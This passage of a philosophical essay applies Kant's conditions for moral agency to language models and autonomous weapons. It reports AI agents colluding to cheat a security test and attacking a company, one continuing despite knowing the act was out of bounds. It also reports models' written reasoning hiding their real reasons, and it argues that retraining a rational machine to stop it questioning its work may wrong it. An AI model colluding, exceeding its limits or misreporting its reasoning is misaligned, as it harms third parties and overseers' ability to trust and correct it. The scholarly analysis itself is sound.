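A sceptic could explain most of this without supposing that models know anything about themselves. People often write about what they want and why they did things, so a model that has learned to continue such writing will produce fluent accounts of its aims whether or not it has any. If so, those accounts reveal nothing about the model, just as an actor who answers questions as Hamlet reveals nothing about himself.

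Some results that look like introspection do have an explanation of this sort. In one kind of experiment, researchers measure a model's activations as it reads short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. They label each description according to the activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to predict the labels of new ones. Success at this task isn't good evidence that the model can sense its own activations, because Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words did at least as well. When they arranged for the labels to have nothing to do with what the descriptions meant, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label, so it had been judging the descriptions rather than its own activations.

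They found the same in a study of conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then read in a text that it is Rome. The model had to predict which of three groups its own internal conflict fell into. On one measure, Google's Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

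But imitation can't explain everything. The models that stated their random weights could not have copied them from anyone. And Lindsey's models named a planted word more often than chance would predict when nothing in the conversation suggested it. So the sceptic should argue instead that models have a few narrow ways of reporting on themselves, which are unreliable and may be quite simple.

It is less clear how much of this matters for Kant's conditions. Singh and colleagues criticise the idea that models have an inner sense that scans their states. They mention another account of self-knowledge, on which you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. Aims may work in a similar way. If someone asks Maria why she is borrowing money, she thinks about the rent due on Friday and what she has decided to do, rather than searching her brain for an intention. Even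 passing or failing every test of inner scanning would not show whether a model knows its aim in this way.

It matters more whether a model's account of its aim influences what it does. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that this text often doesn't contain their real reasons. When researchers planted hints about the right answer in a question, models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. In the other cases, the text was like the account of a merchant who talks about fairness when his real concern is the competition. The written reasoning may still have influenced the answer, since a model can follow a hint and also check the sum, but one can't infer the model's maxim from it.

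### How far the results reach

Models clearly understand their aims in the weakest of the four senses, because they behave as if they had goals. Some evidence suggests that they also represent goals. In the "bread" experiment, an internal state seems to represent the word the model is about to produce, and changing that state changes the model's later report of what it meant.

The third sense is knowing that a goal is one's own, and the results show this only in part. Models can sometimes report a tendency that training gave them, as the risk-seeking models did. But they miss most such tendencies when asked a general question, and the model that pursued high scores could not state the aim that unified its behaviour. Several of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

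None of the experiments demonstrates the fourth sense, the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and to act on the answer, which the first condition requires. Lindsey found that models can adjust their internal states to some extent. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. But the model was following an instruction and had no view about whether aquariums were worth thinking about.

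An experimenter could test the fourth sense by telling one of the risk-seeking models that the money it is about to gamble is a child's school fees, and telling another that the money is in blue envelopes. If only the school fees made a model play safe, that would be some evidence that it can reconsider its aim for a good reason. If it gambled the fees while accurately describing itself as risk-seeking, its self-knowledge would have had no effect on its choice.

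### Judging itself and others

A simple experiment could also test the second condition. Suppose a customer-service assistant marks an unresolved complaint as resolved to meet a target. The experimenter describes this act to a model three times, changing only whether the model itself, another model or a human clerk did it, and asks for a verdict each time. A model that excused only itself would resemble Kant's wrongdoer, who wants everyone else to keep the rule.

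The experimenter would have to make sure that the model regarded the act as its own. The models Lindsey tested usually disowned words that someone else had inserted into their responses, so a model might condemn the false record and correctly add that it had never made one. It would be better to let the model make the false record and then ask about it.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what would be right in a situation, what they expected people to do and what they would do themselves. The models' answers about what they would do generally matched their judgements of what was right and differed from their predictions of what people would do. For example, given a hypothetical story about a cousin who has stolen from his employer, a model might answer that fairness requires reporting him, predict that most people would protect him out of loyalty, and answer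 that it would report him.

This is a kind of consistency, and it also bears on the sceptic's view. If the models simply reproduced what people do, their decisions should have matched their predictions. But people write about what they ought to do at least as often as about what they do, so the models may have been reproducing what people say they ought to do. The decisions also had no consequences for the models, which have no cousin or family to face afterwards. Similarly, a month before his rent was due, Tom might have said with complete confidence that he would never lie to a friend.

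It is also unclear whether a model judges from a single standpoint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A user could probably get the same model to condemn Tom as a strict Kantian and then defend him as someone who thinks lenders should look after themselves. People can argue both sides in a debating club too, but Maria's friends can ask her afterwards what she really thinks and hold her to it when she next needs money. If a model's verdict depends on who is asking, it is hard to say which verdict should count against its own conduct. *Anthropomorphism* recommends studying what models write about moral questions separately from whether they are morally competent.

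### Fishing and sharing

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents, each group running on copies of one model, fish in a shared lake. Many of these groups emptied it. The researchers suspected that the models had failed to work out what their overfishing would lead to. So they borrowed the idea of universalisation from moral psychology and added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink.

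An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the sentence. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit. The agents want the same catch each month and take whatever is left if there isn't enough.

| Catch each agent wants | Stock, month 1 | Stock, month 2 | Stock, month 3 | Stock, month 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
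| 10 tonnes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 tonnes | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 14 tonnes | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the first month, each agent would read that if everyone takes more than 10 tonnes, there will be fewer fish next month. An agent that had planned to take 14 tonnes could see that its plan would fail if the others did the same.

The sentence doesn't help every model. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full twelve months without it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama and Qwen models failed, typically because they took more than 70% of the fish in the first month. With the sentence added, the Llama-2 models and one of the Qwen models did no better.

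Even where such a sentence works, its success is limited evidence that the agent meets the second condition. The sentence gives the agent the result of universalising, so the agent doesn't have to universalise for itself. An agent that takes fewer fish may also only be protecting its own future catches, as Kant's nation of devils would. The fishing-hook story that psychologists told human participants avoids this problem, because John's hook does no damage. A model that objected to John only when the others also wanted the hook could not be objecting because it predicted a disaster. Testing a model would require a new story, though, because the model may have read about this one in training.

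*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 20 coins. If three do so and the fourth keeps his 10, each player gets 15 coins from the pot, so the fourth ends up with 25 and the others with 15. Like Tom, he does well only because the others don't do the same, since if everyone kept their coins, everyone would end up with 10.

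The players in the study could also spend their own money to enforce cooperation, so they could act on their judgements of one another. Ordinary language models cooperated steadily and supported cooperation with rewards. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less over time, or erratically, and these failures were associated with reasoning about how to maximise their own gains. This is consistent with Kant's view that perfect reasoning need not bring morality with it. The study covers models from 2025 or earlier, and the game format may have led models to assume they were supposed to win.

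Some evidence also comes from outside laboratory games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together to cheat on a security test attacked the company Hugging Face. One agent judged another's activity malicious and stayed out of it. A second objected to a peer's plan on ethical grounds, and the peer then dropped it. But METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but carried on, partly because its peers were doing it. Judging by its written reasoning, it treated their participation as permission, which Kant's test doesn't allow.

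## What the standard implies for building and using machines

No language model has clearly met Kant's standard, but engineers might one day build a machine that does. In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that Kant's ethics would forbid them to build it. White quotes his argument at length in *Autonomous Reboot* and tries to answer it.

### Tonkens's challenge

The argument runs roughly as follows:

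1. A Kantian artificial moral agent must be rational and free.
2. A free agent can act wrongly as well as rightly.
3. The people who build ethical machines want machines that always act rightly.
4. They would build a Kantian machine only to serve human ends, and so would treat it merely as a means.
5. They would then be asking the machine to obey a law that they broke by making it.
6. A machine that understood this law would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent.

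Tonkens adds that such a machine would deserve rights and standing like those of human beings. He thinks we should refuse to grant these to machines unless someone gives us good reasons to, and he assumes that machine ethicists don't want to grant them either.

*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* also argues that the moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that could break it, and that nobody can hold a being accountable without this "ought". To build a genuine moral agent, engineers would therefore have to make it capable of immoral behaviour. The paper concludes that we can't morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

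But an agent that can do wrong may rarely do it. A bookkeeper who could empty the firm's account at any time may work there for thirty years without taking a cent, and her employer is right to rely on her, even though he has no guarantee that she will stay honest. Hooker and Kim think a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, which would give him that guarantee, but they reach this conclusion by denying that wrongdoing is action at all.

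An unfree machine wouldn't be guaranteed to be safe either. White cites Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that a perfectly safe robot would need almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in every conceivable situation. A delivery robot with the rule "never leave a parcel in the rain" might take a box of insulin back to the depot while a diabetic waits for it upstairs. So makers can't get perfection from any machine, and can at most choose which kind of failure to risk.

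### Whether the maker does wrong

White accepts that a Kantian machine must be free and that perfect safety is impossible, but denies that its makers necessarily treat it merely as a means.

White starts from Kant's remark that someone who has followed his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him. White infers that engineers don't violate the categorical imperative if they make the machine in good conscience and let it exist as an end in itself. But a good conscience isn't enough to show that they have met the imperative. As Benossi and Bernecker explain in Kim and Schönecker's collection, a person's conscience in Kant's sense is her judgment of whether she has submitted her maxim to practical reason, not of what her duty objectively is, so an engineer can examine her plan honestly and still misjudge it.

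White has a better case if the makers let the machine live as an end in itself, because Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. Lena's parents wanted a successor for their pharmacy and may have had her partly for that reason, but they didn't treat her merely as a means if they would have let her become a drummer. Likewise, a company can build a Kantian robot to deliver parcels without wronging it, but would wrong it by forcing it to keep delivering after it had found a good reason to stop.

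If making the machine need not be wrong, its makers need not be hypocrites, and the machine need not despise its own existence. Even if its makers had acted badly, the machine would not have to despise its existence. If a couple have a daughter only to qualify for a larger flat, their maxim may be bad, but she has no reason to think that she ought not to exist. This is because the categorical imperative tests the maxims on which people act, and being born was not something she did.

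White also uses Versenyi to argue that people may be *obliged* to create Kantian machines. According to Versenyi, it doesn't matter to morality what kind of body a moral agent has, and people who could further moral ends by making such agents would neglect a natural gift if they didn't. This argument proves too much, because it would also oblige most adults to have children, who usually grow up to be moral agents. The duty to develop one's talents leaves people free to choose which ones, so an engineer might use hers to build water pumps instead.

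The reply therefore shows that making a Kantian machine can be permissible, but only for makers who would give up control over it. A courier company that wants a robot it can always command should build a different kind of robot. Tonkens could welcome this result, since he expected machine ethicists wouldn't want to build free machines. But their reluctance to grant such machines rights is only a reason not to build them. If one existed, they couldn't deny it dignity on Kantian grounds, because Kant bases the dignity of every rational nature on autonomy (4:436).

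### Stopping a machine from becoming an agent

A company might be tempted to avoid the problem by keeping its machines just short of moral agency. Benossi and Bernecker point out that people use robots for jobs too dull, dirty or dangerous for humans, and that it would be wrong to exploit a person this way. So a robot that became a person would be less useful to its owner, even though it had gained abilities.

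Kant holds that virtue can and must be taught (6:477), and Benossi and Bernecker take him to be committed to letting children develop into moral agents. They don't think we owe the same to robots. The Kant scholar Allen Wood proposes that we should respect beings with potential rationality, or with some of the abilities on which rationality depends, and Korsgaard holds that animals matter because things can be good or bad for them. Benossi and Bernecker think robots qualify on neither account, because robots have no potential for practical reason and anything like a desire in them would result from our programming.

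Benossi and Bernecker also apply the formula of universal law. If everyone prevented human beings from becoming moral agents, humanity would lose its ability to act morally. But we can will a world in which everyone prevents robots from becoming moral agents. They conclude that we may do this as long as our intention is "consistent with the respect of human life and its rational nature".

This argument relies on their earlier conclusion that robots can't become moral agents. If that conclusion is true, there is no moral agency to prevent. If it is false, we need to know how far the robot has already developed. An engineer who decides not to start building a Kantian machine has failed nobody, like a couple who decide not to have a child. But suppose another engineer's robot has begun to ask whether its deliveries are worth making, and to act on its answers, and she retrains it to stop asking.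 She can't defend herself by saying that it never had the potential for practical reason.

Her intention matters too. She might retrain the robot because it drives past a school and she can't yet predict what it will do. Another engineer might retrain it because a robot that asks questions could eventually demand wages. Both intentions are consistent with respect for *human* life and *human* reason, so the condition as worded would permit both. But at the end of their chapter, Benossi and Bernecker refer more broadly to respecting rational nature in ourselves and in others. This broader wording fits Kant better, since his formula protects rational beings of any species, and it would rule out retraining a rational robot just to keep it as unpaid labour.

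Either engineer might also be unsure what she has built. White imagines a robot that stops cleaning to rescue a neighbour's cat from a burning house. It looks like a moral agent, but a cunning robot could have started the fire to look like a hero. And a robot that cares about cats may work for years without coming across a fire.

### Who answers for a machine that fails the standard

Machines that aren't moral agents raise a more immediate problem, because they can do serious harm without being accountable for it. Ulgen finds four features in Kant's account of rational agency:

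- the capacity to understand and reason,
- the capacity to set universal moral rules and be subject to them,
- practical reasoning, which sets moral ends,
- the capacity to reflect and deliberate before acting.

The capacity to deliberate is close to the first condition of moral agency, knowing one's own aim, because someone who deliberates can ask whether her aim is worth pursuing. The capacity to set universal rules and be subject to them covers much of the second condition, judging others who act for the same aim, because a person who judges others by such a rule must accept the same judgement of herself.

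Ulgen contrasts the human will with what she calls a "machine will". A human will develops through character and experience, and a person can question the rules or go against them. A machine may learn rules of behaviour from a store of past cases, and a swarm of autonomous weapons may even develop principles for avoiding collisions. But these rules only coordinate machines with one another. In her view, the machines don't understand freedom or choose between degrees of right and wrong. Learning from experience can't separate the two wills, since people learn that way too, and the heteronomy argument fails if it relies only on where a machine's rules came from. Whether the machine can question what it has learned, which Ulgen also asks, is a better basis for the distinction.

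Because machines lack this kind of will, Ulgen concludes that humans remain responsible for what machines do and for the rules machines follow. Humans design, test and deploy the machines, so it is up to humans to make sure that the rules could hold for everyone. She also distinguishes trust from reliability. We can rely on a machine that rarely makes errors, but questions about trust should be about the people who build and use it.

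Suppose an army installs an autonomous gun above a mountain road. The gun was trained to recognise fighters using recordings of desert battles, and it kills a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. The gun can't do right or wrong. But its engineer may have known that she had tested it only on desert recordings, and the commander may have known that farmers used the road. The commander's maxim might be "when guarding a road would endanger my soldiers, I will leave it to a gun that can't tell farmers from fighters, in order to keep my soldiers safe." The farmers couldn't accept that principle, and the commander is to blame for acting on it, even though he never aimed at anyone.

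Blame is harder to assign if everybody was careful and the gun learned something nobody could have foreseen. Ulgen worries about this kind of unpredictability in machines that generate their own rules. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the shot, but someone decided to arm a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

White compares engineers to parents, who may be liable for what their children do. But parents become less responsible as their children grow up and become responsible for their own actions. If machines follow duties without being agents, as Sanwoolu proposes, they never take on any of this responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who make and use them.

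Ulgen prefers weapons that keep a human at the centre of the decision, with the power to abort an attack. She warns that the communication link may fail or someone may hack the system, so there must be a backup that can suspend the operation. The human also needs enough time to think. If an operator has two seconds to press the abort button, the army has made her take the blame for an attack she has little control over.

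### Whether machines can hold back

Ulgen claimed in 2017 that machines can't appraise a situation, exercise judgement, and refrain from acting or limit the harm they do. She says robots lack the human instinct to pull back at the last minute. This matters in war because the law forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage expected, and judging how many is too many takes discretion.

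This claim is now too strong for machines in general. During the attack on Hugging Face, a few of OpenAI's agents held back in response to what their peers were doing or saying, without a human stopping them, although such restraint was rare. But they were language models working on computer networks, so we can infer little from their behaviour about a gun with a much simpler program. A missile that aborts when its camera detects a bus also holds back, but only because somebody anticipated that situation.

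An objection based on what machines can't do may therefore weaken as they improve. Ulgen cites the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because people settle the weapon's decisions in advance, without considering the individual target. This objection might not apply to a weapon that could consider the farmer and his pipe when he appeared on the road.

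Ulgen's Kantian objection would remain even then. She argues that an army uses such a weapon for a relative end, which is one that matters only because somebody wants it. Killing a target in the hope of preventing later harm is an example. She adds that the target has dignity, which nothing can replace. She would allow autonomous weapons to track and identify people but not to kill them. Benossi and Bernecker agree with her that sparing soldiers the trauma of killing doesn't justify having a robot do the killing.

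But a soldier with a rifle may also kill in the hope of preventing later harm, so by this argument most killing in war may be wrong, whether a person or a machine does it. Ulgen adds that using a machine puts the dignity of the soldiers it protects above that of their targets, because the soldiers don't have to face the people they kill. As she recognises, that objection also applies to remote pilots, and it presumably applies to gunners who fire at a target thirty kilometres away.

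Her remarks about accountability apply more specifically to machines. She says that holding wrongdoers to account is part of respecting people as equal members of a moral community, and she doubts that a machine could ever take part in this. A soldier who shot the farmer could be made to face the farmer's family and explain why he fired, but the gun couldn't, even if it kept a perfect record of its calculations.

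This may not be enough to rule out the gun. Suppose soldiers guarding the road would mistake five in every thousand farmers for fighters, and the gun would mistake only two. Ulgen opposes adding up lives because it treats the people who die as mere objects. But each farmer could prefer the gun because it lowers his own risk of being shot, and a Kantian who asks what the people affected could accept has to take that preference into account. The farmers could also insist that a particular officer decide each morning whether to switch the gun on, and answer to them if it kills one of them.
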